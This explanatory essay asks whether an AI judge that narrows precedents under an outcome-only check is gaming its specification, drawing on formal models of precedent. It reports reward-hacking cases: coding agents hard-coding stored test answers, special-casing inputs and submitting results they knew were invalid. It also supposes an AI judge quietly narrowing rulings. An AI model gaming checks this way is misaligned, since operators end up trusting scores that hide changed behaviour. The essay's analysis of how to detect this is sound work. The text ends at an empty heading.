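# Precedent narrowing by an AI judge as specification gaming against outcome-only checks

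## The verdict check and how narrowing a precedent passes it

An AI judge is an AI system that decides legal cases and writes reasons for its decisions. Like a human judge, it works under a founding text, such as a constitution, a company charter or a set of arbitration rules. Founding texts use general words such as "discriminate" or "reasonable", and past rulings settle much of what those words mean in practice. A precedent is a past ruling that later judges must respect. Its recorded reason, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, is the ground on which the court based its decision.

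Systems close to this description already handle private disputes. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The association trained the system on its own past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The firm describes the system as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. The parties check the system's understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator can revise each award before issuing it, so the system is not a full AI judge. In its announcement, the association mentions accuracy tests but does not explain how they work.

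One natural test is to have the system decide a fixed set of past cases again. Each case is a reference ruling, recorded with its facts, result and reason. Operators want such a set because each time they replace the underlying model, retrain it or rewrite its instructions, someone has to check whether the judge still applies the founding text as it did before. Software engineers do much the same with regression tests, which check that each new version of a program still produces the known correct outputs for old inputs.

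The easiest way to score the exercise is an outcome-only check, which compares the AI judge's verdicts with the recorded results and ignores its reasons. If the set holds 200 rulings and the judge reaches the recorded result in all of them, it scores 100%. A short program can do the comparison because each verdict is a single value, for one side or the other. Reasons are harder to score because the same ground can be worded in many ways, so a grader (a person or another model) has to read the AI judge's output and mark it.

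### The assistance dog

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the following example, slightly simplified here. An airline refused to let a passenger bring a dog on board, and the passenger complained of discrimination. The dog was the passenger's assistance animal, it was on a leash, and it posed a safety risk. Each of these is a factor, a legally relevant fact that favours one side. The first two favour the passenger, and the safety risk favours the airline. The court ruled for the passenger on the sole ground that the dog was an assistance animal.

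Suppose an AI judge decides the case in this reference ruling again. It finds for the passenger, as the court did. In its rationale, its written reasons for the verdict, it rests the decision on two facts together, that the dog was an assistance animal and that it was on a leash. Both facts were present in the original case, so this narrower rule gives the same verdict and the outcome-only check records a match.

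Then a passenger brings an assistance dog that is off the leash and poses the same safety risk. Under the recorded reason, this passenger wins, because the court has already held that a dog's status as an assistance animal outweighs the risk. The old ruling does not apply under the AI judge's version, so the judge can find for the airline and still have a perfect score on the reference set.

The AI judge can state the leash requirement openly and still pass the check, because the rationale is not one of the check's inputs. Any other fact that was present in the old case and helped the winning side would also work. Mullins shows in a formal model that adding such facts to the rule never changes the old result. The check can catch some invented requirements, though. If the AI judge had required the passenger to buy a separate ticket for the dog, which nobody did in the old case, its rule would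 no longer support the recorded verdict, and the check would probably find a mismatch.

### Following, distinguishing, narrowing, overruling

A later judge who meets the dog ruling has four main ways of dealing with it.

| Treatment | The later case | What the judge does | What remains of the dog ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Assistance dog, off the leash, safety risk | Finds for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal | All of it |
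| Distinguishing | The same, but the passenger also failed to give the airline notice | Finds for the airline because of the missing notice, a fact the old case lacked | All of it, with a new ruling beside it |
| Narrowing | Assistance dog, off the leash, safety risk | Holds that the dog ruling also depended on the leash, and finds for the airline | Its result, and a rule for leashed assistance animals |
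| Overruling | Assistance dog, on a leash, safety risk | Holds that the dog ruling was wrong, and finds for the airline | Nothing |

An outcome-only check would catch the overruling, because a judge who thinks the dog ruling is wrong will decide its facts the other way. The check correctly passes following and distinguishing, since they don't change the recorded reason. It also passes narrowing, even though narrowing does change the reason.

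Distinguishing and narrowing can look alike in a written judgment, since both point to some difference between the old case and the new one. Distinguishing relies on a fact in the new case that the earlier court did not have before it. In Mullins's example, the court reached the dog ruling this way. An earlier passenger had lost a dispute over a pet crocodile, which was leashed or caged, because the animal was a safety risk. The court in the dog case could find for its passenger without contradicting that decision, because the dog was an assistance animal and the crocodile was not. In narrowing, the judge picks out a fact of the *old* case that the new one lacks, and treats it as necessary to the earlier decision although the earlier court did not rely on it.

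Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation" and regards it as a constrained kind of overruling that takes away some of the precedent's force but leaves it governing cases with all the facts of the original. Grant Lamond, whom Mullins discusses, counts the same move as a second way of distinguishing and thinks that for most purposes the label does not matter. Under either label, the passenger with the unleashed dog has lost the protection.

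Lawyers more often say "narrowing", but Re (2014) uses the word in a slightly different sense in *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court*. For Re, a court narrows a precedent when it declines to apply it even though the court itself thinks the precedent is best read to apply. That definition suits precedents whose meaning is open to argument. Mullins sets ambiguity aside and considers a later court that replaces a clear reason with a more demanding one. Mullins's account fits a reference ruling better because the ruling's reason is written in the record.

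The US Supreme Court's treatment of *Flast v. Cohen* shows how far a real court can narrow a precedent. A review of Re's essay on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, traces the steps. Many readers first thought *Flast* let people sue the government simply as taxpayers in broad areas. Later decisions confined it to challenges based on specific constitutional limits on taxing and spending, then to challenges to certain actions of the legislature under the Establishment Clause (the ban on official religion). A further decision excluded tax credits. After all these decisions, the taxpayers who brought *Flast* would still have been allowed to sue. A test limited to their case would have detected no change at any step, even though fewer and fewer other people could rely on the decision.

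### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is AI researchers' term for meeting the letter of a test while defeating its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They compare specification gaming to a student copying homework answers and learning nothing.

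This definition doesn't require intent to cheat. Krakovna and colleagues blame the way people specify the task, and they accept that ingenious good solutions and gaming lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate them. Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on the designer's purpose. Researchers who work on language models more often use the term "reward hacking", particularly when the objective is a training reward or a test score.

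The closest documented case to narrowing comes from a logic puzzle. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a general rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual kind of automatic checker could accept an answer that only gave each train its correct label. Some models gave up on finding a rule and listed the labels: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. One GPT-5 answer was written as a rule, but its condition only named particular cars. To expose these answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, left colours and other attributes alone, and ran the same answers through the checker again, so that only real rules would still pass.

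GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, produced such shortcuts on 184 of the 250 puzzles in the hardest tier, while the full GPT-5 produced four in 1,000 puzzles across all tiers. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning against automatic checkers. No model in their comparison took the shortcut without this training, but neither did two of the three OLMo models that had it, and OpenAI's models are only presumed to have had it. Their own training run provides better evidence. A small model learned the shortcut when it was rewarded for correct labels alone, but not when the rule also had to work after renaming.

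The list of trains resembles what lawyers call confining a case to its facts, which is the extreme form of narrowing. Changing the train names breaks the list because the names are arbitrary. But changing the names of the passenger, the airline and the dog doesn't change the narrowed rule's verdict, because the rule depends on the leash, a real and legally relevant feature of the dog. Exposing the narrowing takes a targeted test case, which is an invented case whose correct verdict depends on one chosen part of the recorded reason. Here, the test case would remove the leash and keep everything else the same.

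*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a blunter example from programming. It tested coding agents, which are language models that write and run software on their own, by having them build 30 substantial programs. The agents could see one set of tests, each covering a single feature. A hidden set combined the same features and added no new requirements. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, which the agent had obtained by running an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent favoured high scores on the visible tests, so it selected the table.

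Most of the failures that Zhao and colleagues found were less flagrant. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had worked through the visible tests one at a time and built each feature separately, so the parts could not work together. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate. An AI judge could likewise narrow precedents without planning to, by settling on whatever rule fit the recorded results.

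Some gaming is harder to explain as an accident. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered software tests to contradict the written task, so a model could pass only by departing from its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set drawn from real software projects and 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems. One of its methods was special casing, in which the program checks for the exact input used in the test and returns the expected answer only for that input. On one version of the short problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%.

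That remedy does not always work so well. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of artificial machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents counted as reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents frequently submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Because the shortcuts were planted, the 57.1% rate measures how readily agents take an available shortcut, not how often they do so in ordinary work.

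None of these systems was deciding legal cases. The claim to be tested is that an AI judge under an outcome-only check also games its specification when it reproduces every recorded result but replaces the recorded reasons with narrower ones. Such a judge meets the letter of the test, because its verdicts match. Whether it defeats the test's purpose depends on why the operator kept the rulings. An operator who only wanted the old disputes to come out the same way has lost nothing, but one who wanted the next passenger with an assistance dog to be able to rely on the rulings has lost what the test was supposed to protect. Human courts also narrow precedents, and Re defends much of the practice against critics who call it "stealth overruling", so narrowing alone doesn't show that a judge is gaming its specification. The questions are then whether, and under what conditions, the claim is right,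 and what check on an AI judge's reasons would reveal a change that its verdicts on the old cases cannot.

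## What a check on verdicts leaves open: formal models of precedent

An outcome-only check leaves an AI judge free to choose its reasons. How much that freedom matters depends on what a precedent binds later judges to. Some legal theorists hold that a past ruling binds only through its facts and result, while others hold that the court's stated reason binds too. Logicians have formalized both views and proved theorems that show in which later cases a judge can avoid a precedent by narrowing it.

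The models descend from HYPO and CATO, two computer programs of the 1980s and 1990s that compared American trade-secrets cases by listing the facts that favoured each side. *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken, 2021) describes the programs as generating the debates good lawyers might have, without computing a winner. The philosopher John Horty later used the same kind of list to work out when past cases leave a court no choice.

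### A ruling as facts, reason and outcome

A case in Horty's model has the same three parts as a reference ruling: the factors present in the dispute, the court's reason, and the outcome. Some of the factors favour the plaintiff and some the defendant. The reason is a set of factors from the dispute that all favour the winner.

In the dog ruling, the reason (assistance animal) is one of two facts that favoured the passenger. In the crocodile ruling, the reason (safety risk) is the only fact that favoured the airline, and the leash or cage favoured the passenger.

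Each case yields a ranking of reasons, which the literature calls a priority order. A court that finds for the passenger despite the safety risk has treated the dog's status as the weightier consideration. With "<" for "has lower priority than", the two rulings give:

- Crocodile: {leash} < {safety risk}
- Dog: {safety risk} < {assistance animal}
- Dog: {safety risk} < {assistance animal, leash}

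The last line follows from the one before it, because an extra fact in the passenger's favour cannot weaken the passenger's side. By the same reasoning, the general definition says that if a court decides a case on reason R, a set of factors U ranks below a set V whenever U contains only losing-side factors from that case and V contains only winning-side factors, including all of R.

A set of cases is consistent if the combined ranking never ranks the same two reasons in both orders. A judge may decide a new case on a given reason if adding the decision keeps the set consistent. The precedents require a verdict for one side when a decision for the other side, on any reason available to it, would make the set inconsistent.

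The only precedent in the dog case was the crocodile ruling. If the court had found for the passenger because the dog was on a leash, the verdict would have been permissible but the reason would not, because that reason would have ranked {safety risk} below {leash}, the reverse of the crocodile ruling.

Prakken proves that, for a consistent set of cases, a much shorter test gives the same answer. The precedents require a verdict for a side exactly when that side won some earlier case that meets two conditions:

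1. Every factor in the earlier court's reason is present in the new case.
2. The new case contains no factor against that side that the earlier case lacked.

### The result model and the reason model

The test just given belongs to the reason model, in which the court's stated reason is part of what binds later courts. Horty set out the model in 2011, drawing on work by Lamond, and developed it with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012). They note two differences from Lamond. Lamond offered reasons as an alternative to the idea that precedents lay down rules, whereas they treat the court's reason as the condition of a rule that later courts can outweigh. Lamond also suggested that a precedent excludes some opposing reasons from consideration, but they found that ranking the reasons was enough.

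The result model, which Horty formalised in 2004, keeps the second condition and tightens the first. The new case must contain *every* factor that favoured the winner in the old one, whether or not the court relied on it. A precedent therefore settles only cases that are at least as strong for the same side. This resembles the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart's theory that a precedent's authority lies in its material facts and its outcome, and that the judge's wording is useful mainly for identifying those facts.

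The table shows the results of both models for five new cases, with the crocodile and dog rulings as the only precedents. "Either" means the precedents allow a verdict for either side.

| New case | Reason model | Result model | Reason model, once a judge has added the leash to the dog ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance dog, on a leash, safety risk | Passenger | Passenger | Passenger |
| The same, and the passenger bought the dog a ticket | Passenger | Passenger | Passenger |
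| Assistance dog, off the leash, safety risk | Passenger | Either | Either |
| Assistance dog, on a leash, safety risk, no advance notice | Either | Either | Either |
| Pet dog, on a leash, safety risk | Airline | Airline | Airline |

The models give different results only for the dog off the leash. Under the reason model, its owner must win because the recorded reason is present and no new fact favors the airline. Under the result model, the missing leash makes the owner's case weaker than the earlier one, so the dog ruling doesn't determine the outcome.

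The crocodile ruling has the same force on both models because its reason already includes the only fact that favoured the airline. This also means nobody can narrow it, since a ruling can be narrowed only if the winner had more in its favour than the court relied on.

Whether narrowing a precedent counts as gaming depends on which of these models applies. An AI judge that adds the leash to the dog ruling releases itself from an obligation if the recorded reason binds, but not under the result model, where that reason never bound it.

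### What narrowing removes

Mullins models narrowing as adding more of the winner's factors to a case's reason, and proves that this can only remove entries from the ranking. If the narrowed ruling ranks a losing reason below a set V, then V contains the enlarged reason. V therefore also contains the original reason, so the original ruling already ranked the losing reason below V. In the dog ruling, adding the leash to the reason removes {safety risk} < {assistance animal} but keeps {safety risk} < {assistance animal, leash}.

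Narrowing a precedent only deletes entries, which cannot create a contradiction, so a consistent set of rulings stays consistent however often a judge narrows it. Adding software to the outcome-only check to search the AI judge's reasons for contradictions with the precedents would therefore not detect narrowing when it happens. The software would flag a judge who relied on the leash alone, but not one who relied on the leash and the dog's status together. In the second case, a contradiction appears only when the judge later finds against the owner of an unleashed assistance dog, and only if the operator has kept the original reason to compare with the new ruling.

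Narrowing also preserves every verdict that the result model requires. A new case that is at least as strong as the old one contains all the facts that helped the old winner, and the enlarged reason consists entirely of such facts. Mullins calls the practice constrained in this sense.

If judges always expand the reason for a decision to include every fact that favoured the winner, the reason model and the result model require the same verdicts in every new case. Mullins derives this equivalence from an earlier theorem of Horty's and expects it to disturb supporters of the reason model, since it suggests that a court's statement of its reasons has no binding force of its own. The American legal realist Karl Llewellyn had informally described the same tendency, in which a later court can always go back to the facts of the earlier case and use them to limit the ruling, in the extreme case confining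 it to those facts.

Mullins replies that the collapse is a limit that courts reach only if nothing restrains their rereading. The reason model also explains why a judge facing the unleashed dog has to follow the dog ruling, distinguish it or offer a new reading of its recorded reason. The result model can't explain this, because it treats the ruling as not applying, so the judge owes no account of it.

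Distinguishing, by contrast, adds to the ranking. When the court in the dog case distinguished the crocodile ruling, it kept {leash} < {safety risk} and added two entries, which gave later passengers with assistance dogs a protection they had lacked. Horty (2015) argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts are best understood as building up a shared ranking of this kind, rather than as making and amending rules. Theorists who think of precedents as rules, much like those in a statute, see less of a contrast between distinguishing and narrowing, because they regard both as amending a rule.

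These theorems concern the reason the judge adopts, but an outcome-only check does not establish that the judge adopts any reason. An AI judge that had only stored the old verdicts would pass the check without being bound even by the result model, and might rule against a passenger whose case was stronger than the recorded one.

### How much of a ruling can disappear

Mullins doesn't put a number on the loss. The arithmetic here uses invented figures and is an illustration, not a published result.

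Suppose ten possible factors favour passengers in disputes of this kind. Six were present in a case that a passenger won, and the court relied on two of them. If the facts on the airline's side are fixed, each new situation is a selection from the ten factors, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. Under the recorded reason, the passenger must win whenever the two factors are present. The other eight can each be present or absent, so the ruling controls 2⁸ = 256 situations. If the judge confines the ruling to its facts, all six factors must be present and only four can vary, so the ruling controls 2⁴ = 16 situations.

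| Facts added to the recorded reason | Different ways to add them | Situations the ruling still controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 256 |
| One | 4 | 128 |
| Two | 6 | 64 |
| Three | 4 | 32 |
| All four | 1 | 16 |

Each added fact halves the number of cases the ruling governs, so even the mildest narrowing removes half of them. The proportions stay the same if the airline's facts vary too. A precedent also governs cases that lack some of the opposing facts, so if the old case had three of them, the broadest and narrowest rulings would each govern eight times as many cases, 2,048 and 128.

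By the same figures, a matching verdict reveals little about the judge's reason. Six facts form 63 non-empty sets, any of which could have been the ground of decision. All 63 support the recorded verdict on the recorded facts, so all pass the outcome-only check. Sixteen of them contain both factors that the court relied on. One of the sixteen is the recorded reason and the other 15 are narrower. Other precedents can rule out some of the 47 reasons that omit a recorded factor, as the crocodile ruling rules out relying on the leash alone. But by Mullins's consistency result, the 15 narrower reasons contradict a precedent only if the recorded reason already did.

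These counts give every situation equal weight, but in practice some matter more than others. If almost every assistance dog travels on a leash, adding the leash to the rule harms very few passengers. Horty and Bench-Capon also point out that the number of factors depends partly on the analyst, since one may record as a single factor what another splits into three. The fall from 256 to 16 shows how quickly the loss can grow, but it doesn't predict how many real disputes would be decided differently.

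A bare result may constrain later courts more than the 16 situations suggest. In *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, Capps (2026) considers US decisions that have no controlling opinion, which on the conventional view bind only the parties. Capps argues that even a precedent that stands only for one defendant's liability on one set of facts obliges later courts to revise their beliefs on the assumption that the judgment was correct.

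A judge who accepts that the dog's owner rightly won and the crocodile's owner rightly lost has to explain the difference. Both animals were restrained, so the explanation must involve the dog's status. But that does not settle whether the leash was also necessary, which is all the next passenger needs to know. An outcome-only check also would not test whether the AI judge had revised its beliefs.

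### Rulings that share a reason

A reference set contains many rulings, and some will rest on the same ground. Mullins adds a second assistance-dog case to the example. This dog also posed a safety risk. Its owner had bought it a separate ticket, and the recorded facts don't include a leash. The court again found for the passenger because the dog was an assistance animal.

A third passenger then arrives with an assistance dog that has neither a leash nor a ticket. To find for the airline, a judge has to narrow each earlier ruling with a different fact, saying that the first depended on the leash and the second on the ticket. Each rereading is formally permissible, but Mullins thinks that such selective treatment will look "opportunistic or unprincipled" when the two cases are closely related.

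Mullins considers turning this into a formal rule. Two cases would count as related if they share a reason and at least one opposing factor, and a judge who narrowed one would have to narrow the other in the same way. The rule would prevent the judge from adding the leash, since it was not among the facts of the second case. But Mullins prefers to treat the demand as one of coherence, which makes some readings hard to justify without forbidding them. A strict rule would give a court's reason force beyond the facts of the cases that applied it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a precedent binds because later courts must treat it as correctly decided on its own facts.

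The second ruling helps an outcome-only check catch one kind of AI judge, the kind that applies the same narrowed rule to every case. If that rule protected only assistance animals on leashes, the judge would have no basis for ruling in the second passenger's favor and would probably get that verdict wrong. In the earlier calculation, four unused facts gave the judge 15 ways to narrow the ruling. If a second ruling rests on the same two factors and shares only two of those four facts, a judge that narrows both rulings in the same way has three ways left, or none if the second ruling shares none of the four facts.

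An operator therefore benefits from choosing two rulings that rest on the same reason but differ in their other facts. The benefit disappears if the AI judge fits a separate reading to each ruling, because it then reproduces both verdicts and the operator can tell only from its rationales that it has treated one principle as two exceptions.

### Missing facts

The dog example is open to argument. The airline's lawyer could say that the dog being off the leash is a fact in the airline's favour. The new case would then contain an opposing fact that the old one lacked, so the later judge could distinguish the old case in the ordinary way, without needing to reinterpret the ruling.

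Mullins concedes that this description seems innocuous and even attractive in the dog example, but gives two reasons for not using it everywhere. First, records have gaps, so a judgment that doesn't mention a leash doesn't establish that there was none. Second, the absence of a helpful fact can be neutral. In a trade-secrets case, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but the absence of a bribe is no reason to find for the defendant. Horty is more critical of the practice itself, which he calls "negative distinguishing" and regards as implied overruling.

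Prakken works out what happens if absences do count for the other side. On the result model nothing changes, because a missing fact already put the new case beyond the precedent's reach. On the reason model, a verdict that the precedent would otherwise require can become optional. In the earlier count, if the absence of any of the ten factors counts in the airline's favour, the recorded reason itself controls only 16 situations, so the judge has narrowed nothing.

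Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, shows that the two models can become equivalent even when facts are simply present or absent. The reason model stays stricter only where a new case can lose some support for one side without giving the other side a new reason. Broughton grants that this can seem paradoxical in a lawsuit, where whatever hurts one party helps the other. He suggests that learning there was no bribe, for example, makes the defendant more likely to win but does not by itself give the court a reason to decide for the defendant.

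Horty suggests settling the matter separately for each factor, and the designer of CATO drew up such a list. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, who created HYPO, were stricter. Prakken reports that they would count a factor's absence in favor of the other side only where a judge had said it counts that way. An operator would need such a list before the AI judge writes its rationale. Without one, the judge can always present the missing leash as a new fact favoring the airline, and nobody can tell whether it narrowed the dog ruling or distinguished it.

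### Facts that come in degrees

Many legally relevant facts are matters of degree, such as how long someone lived abroad or how many outsiders learned a secret. In Prakken's tax example, a person spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there, and the court held that their tax residence had changed. It added that 12 months would have been enough. The next person spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% of their income there. Given what the first court said, it seems this person's tax residence must have changed too.

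In Horty's first model for graded facts, the precedent does not require that verdict. A stay of 24 months is weaker support for a change than one of 30 months, and this difference alone lets the later court avoid the ruling. On a scale, any loss for one side is a gain for the other, so Broughton's condition never holds. The reason model becomes the result model even though no judge has reread anything.

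Horty proposes a repair in *Modifying the reason model* (2020). As Broughton describes it, a single decision now yields a stronger ranking, so a later court can contradict the precedent even when it relies on a reason absent from the old case. Prakken offers a simpler alternative in which the court's reason sets a minimum for every graded fact. If the first ruling stands for "at least 12 months and at least 60%", the person with 24 months and 75% meets both minimums, so the precedent requires a change of residence.

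Either repair restores the difference between following a reason and merely matching a result, but graded facts also give a judge more ways to narrow a precedent. An AI judge could read the tax ruling as requiring any whole number of months abroad from 13 to 30. All 18 of those thresholds are stricter than the one the court stated and still produce the recorded verdict.

### What the models take for granted

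The models start from cases that someone has already divided into factors and reasons. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely if ever name factors explicitly, and that researchers identified the factors in trade-secrets law by using legal treatises as well as the judgments. The models also assume that each case has one plain rule, but in practice a court may give several or none, or its judges may agree on the result for different reasons. Lamond thinks that later courts usually construct the reason for a decision, and that they are bound by its substance rather than its wording.

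In a reference set, someone writes down the reason for each old judgment, and that person can be wrong. An AI judge that departs from a badly recorded reason may have read the judgment more accurately than the person who recorded it. An operator therefore has to be confident in its record before it treats a departure from it as narrowing.

The theorems about narrowing also assume that the original rulings are consistent, but a large collection may not be. Horty and Bench-Capon cite work showing that a single theory rarely explains every case in a substantial set. On the standard definition, one contradiction anywhere makes the precedents require both verdicts in every new case, so they cannot be used to test a verdict. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* generalises the reason model to give sensible answers for inconsistent sets. An operator with several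 hundred real rulings would probably need a model of this kind.

Finally, the basic models go directly from factors to an outcome, while real courts take intermediate steps. A court first decides whether a dog is an assistance animal, perhaps from its training and papers, and then whether refusing it was discrimination. Researchers have built models with such steps but still disagree about them. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025), for instance, answers criticisms from Bench-Capon, arguing that he seems to treat intermediate factors as matters of degree in some of his examples.

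The missing steps matter because a judge can narrow a precedent by reading one of its terms more narrowly. Suppose the dog in the reference ruling had an official certificate, and the AI judge holds that only certified dogs are assistance animals. The judge still reaches the recorded verdict and gives the recorded reason word for word, but it then rules against the next passenger, whose dog is trained but has no certificate.

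## When narrowing is ordinary judging and when it is gaming

A judge who adds a leash or certificate requirement to the dog ruling takes protection away from later passengers. Legal theorists disagree about whether this is wrong. Their answers depend on how much authority they think the earlier court had over later ones.

### What a later court may do to an earlier ruling

On Goodhart's view, the judge has removed nothing binding from the precedent, because only the material facts and the outcome ever bound later courts. *What About the Precedent* (2021), an information-theoretic analysis of common law, gives his reason, which is that many judgments contain little or no reasoning, so the facts and the result must determine what they stand for. Llewellyn gave more weight to the court's stated reason and treated it as the rule of the case at first sight. But he pointed out that a later court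 can invoke the principle that a judge may decide only what is before him. The dog case did not involve an unleashed dog, so on this principle the court could not have settled how the rule applies to one.

Some writers on English law accept that a court's reason binds later courts but let those courts narrow it. Mullins reports that Rupert Cross and J. W. Harris, in their treatise on precedent, follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in describing a "residual power to restrict the scope" of a ruling. They value it as a check on the first court, which could otherwise extend its own reach by writing broadly. The House of Lords did something similar with a doctrine that shielded employers when one employee injured another. It read the older cases as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

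Mullins thinks this approach confuses the power to distinguish a ruling on a new fact with the power to narrow it using a fact the earlier court already had. A court has authority only over the facts in front of it, so a later judge may distinguish its ruling on a new fact. But in the dog case the court knew about the leash and chose not to rely on it. A later judge who adds the leash to the rule overrides a choice that the earlier court had the authority to make. Mullins and Llewellyn start from nearly the same premise but disagree about whether the court had before it a dog that happened to be on a leash or only the question of leashed dogs.

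Horty and Mullins both class narrowing as overruling, though Mullins calls it a constrained kind. Mullins concludes that a later court must be expressly given the power to narrow a clear reason, and sees good grounds for allowing narrowing only where courts can also overrule.

On Re's account, which looks to the precedent's text, a court that may overrule its own decisions may also narrow them if its reading is reasonable and fits the rest of the law. The standard is lower than for overruling because a narrowed precedent survives and a later court can widen it again. The judge only has to think that the old case's rule was too broad, not that its outcome was wrong.

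The precedent must be ambiguous, though. For example, its passages may conflict, or its rule may leave room for unstated exceptions. If the earlier court considered a limit and rejected it, a later court cannot read that limit into the precedent. Here Re expressly departs from theories that let a court set a case aside on any ground consistent with its facts.

The main attack on the practice is *The Wages of Stealth Overruling*, a 2010 article by the law professor Barry Friedman. As Re quotes it, Friedman wants any distinction to be "germane to the purpose or justification for the rule itself". According to Paul Horwitz's review of the article for Jotwell, stealth overruling also involves justices knowing that their distinction is unfaithful to the precedent and hiding this to avoid the publicity of an open overruling. *Confining Cases to Their Facts* (Rice and Boeglin, 2019) argues that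 the extreme form of narrowing achieves nearly what overruling would, with much less trouble.

Re replies that narrowing involves little stealth, because dissenting justices complain about it in their published opinions and journalists read the dissents. This defence doesn't transfer well to an AI judge under an outcome-only check. Unless the operator has arranged otherwise, the judge sits alone, so no colleague dissents, and nobody scoring the test reads its rationales.

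Friedman's account of the two audiences applies better to an AI judge. In Horwitz's summary, lawyers and officials learn from a stealth overruling that the law has changed, while the public still sees stability. Horwitz doubts that the public follows the Court closely enough for this to explain what the justices do. But an operator does look at the test score. Under an outcome-only check, the operator would see a score of 100% even though lawyers in later cases would see the leash requirement.

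### Three conditions

Applied to an AI judge that narrows a reference ruling, the definition of specification gaming gives three conditions:

1. The AI judge passes the check.
2. The people who set the check meant the recorded reasons to bind.
3. The narrower reason gives the judge a freedom that they meant to deny it.

The formal models show that a narrowing meets the first condition if it adds only facts that favoured the side that won the earlier case. Whether it meets the other two conditions depends on what the operator wanted.

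An operator can decide what its own rulings should bind a judge to without settling the theorists' debate, and courts make similar choices. Tyler explains in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* that in most American courts, a statement in a judgment binds only if it was necessary for the outcome. Several state courts and one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, use a broader definition that includes any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. Tyler finds that after the Ninth Circuit adopted this definition, it became more likely to follow its precedents where the parties disputed which statements were binding. This compares one court before and after a change, so other causes are possible, but it suggests that a written definition of what binds can affect how judges treat old cases.

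The operator's view changes whether an AI judge that adds the leash to the dog ruling is gaming the check. The table gives the answer under each view, assuming that the recorded reason is clear and that the operator has not given the AI judge power to overrule.

| The operator's view | What adding the leash amounts to | Is it gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart | Restating what the facts and result already bound judges to | No, because the recorded reason never bound the judge |
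| Raz, Cross and Harris | Using a power that later courts have | Only if the operator withheld that power |
| Re | Partial overruling | Yes, though not if the reason had been ambiguous and the reading reasonable |
| Mullins | Constrained overruling | Yes |
| Horty | Overruling | Yes |
| Friedman | Stealth overruling, if the judge knows and hides it | Yes, and the knowledge and concealment make it worse |

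Keeping a written reason for each ruling is some evidence that an operator cared about more than results, but it might have kept the reasons as background for human readers. An operator that leaves this question open invites the AI judge to choose among the theories in the table, all of which have respectable defenders.

The third condition excludes changes of wording that make no difference. If the founding text requires every animal in the cabin to be on a leash, the passenger with the unleashed dog loses anyway, so adding the leash to the dog ruling gives the judge no new freedom. The same is true if the judge still honours a second ruling that protects assistance dogs on the same ground and involved no leash. The condition also excludes freedom that the operator never meant to deny, such as the freedom to distinguish a case in which the passenger gave no notice. An operator who suspects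 gaming should therefore be able to describe at least one possible case that the recorded rulings decide but the judge's versions leave open.

### When the recorded reason is unclear

Whether a narrow reading is honest often depends on the exact words of the judgment. The court in the dog case might have written any of these sentences:

- "The dog was an assistance animal, and that is enough to decide this case."
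- "The airline should have carried this assistance animal, which its owner kept properly restrained."
- "The dog was an assistance animal, and we would say the same if it had been loose."

The first sentence gives a clear reason, so a judge who adds a leash requirement is changing that reason. The third expressly rules out such a requirement. The second could mean that restraint mattered or just describe the dog. A judge who reads it as requiring a leash may be wrong about the best reading and still be doing what Re considers legitimate.

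Re extends this to lower courts in a SCOTUSblog post, *When lower courts don't follow Supreme Court precedent*. He suggests that unclear precedent works as a kind of delegation, because it leaves lower courts room to adjust the rule. People affected by it also know not to rely too heavily on what looks like the best reading. A higher court can prevent this by stating clear rules, and so can an operator. If the judgment contains the second sentence but the operator records the reason as "assistance animal" and tells the AI judge to follow the record, the operator has already chosen the broader reading.

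A judge that dislikes a result could call almost any text ambiguous. Re's requirement that the reading be reasonable limits this, but someone still has to judge what is reasonable. Friedman's requirement that a distinction be germane helps somewhat, because a leash bears on the safety risk the court had to weigh, while a separate ticket has little to do with it. An operator can also compare how the AI judge treats similar wording across cases. If it finds a phrase clear when the airline benefits and ambiguous when the passenger does, ambiguity is probably not the real reason for its reading.

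### When the judge announces the change

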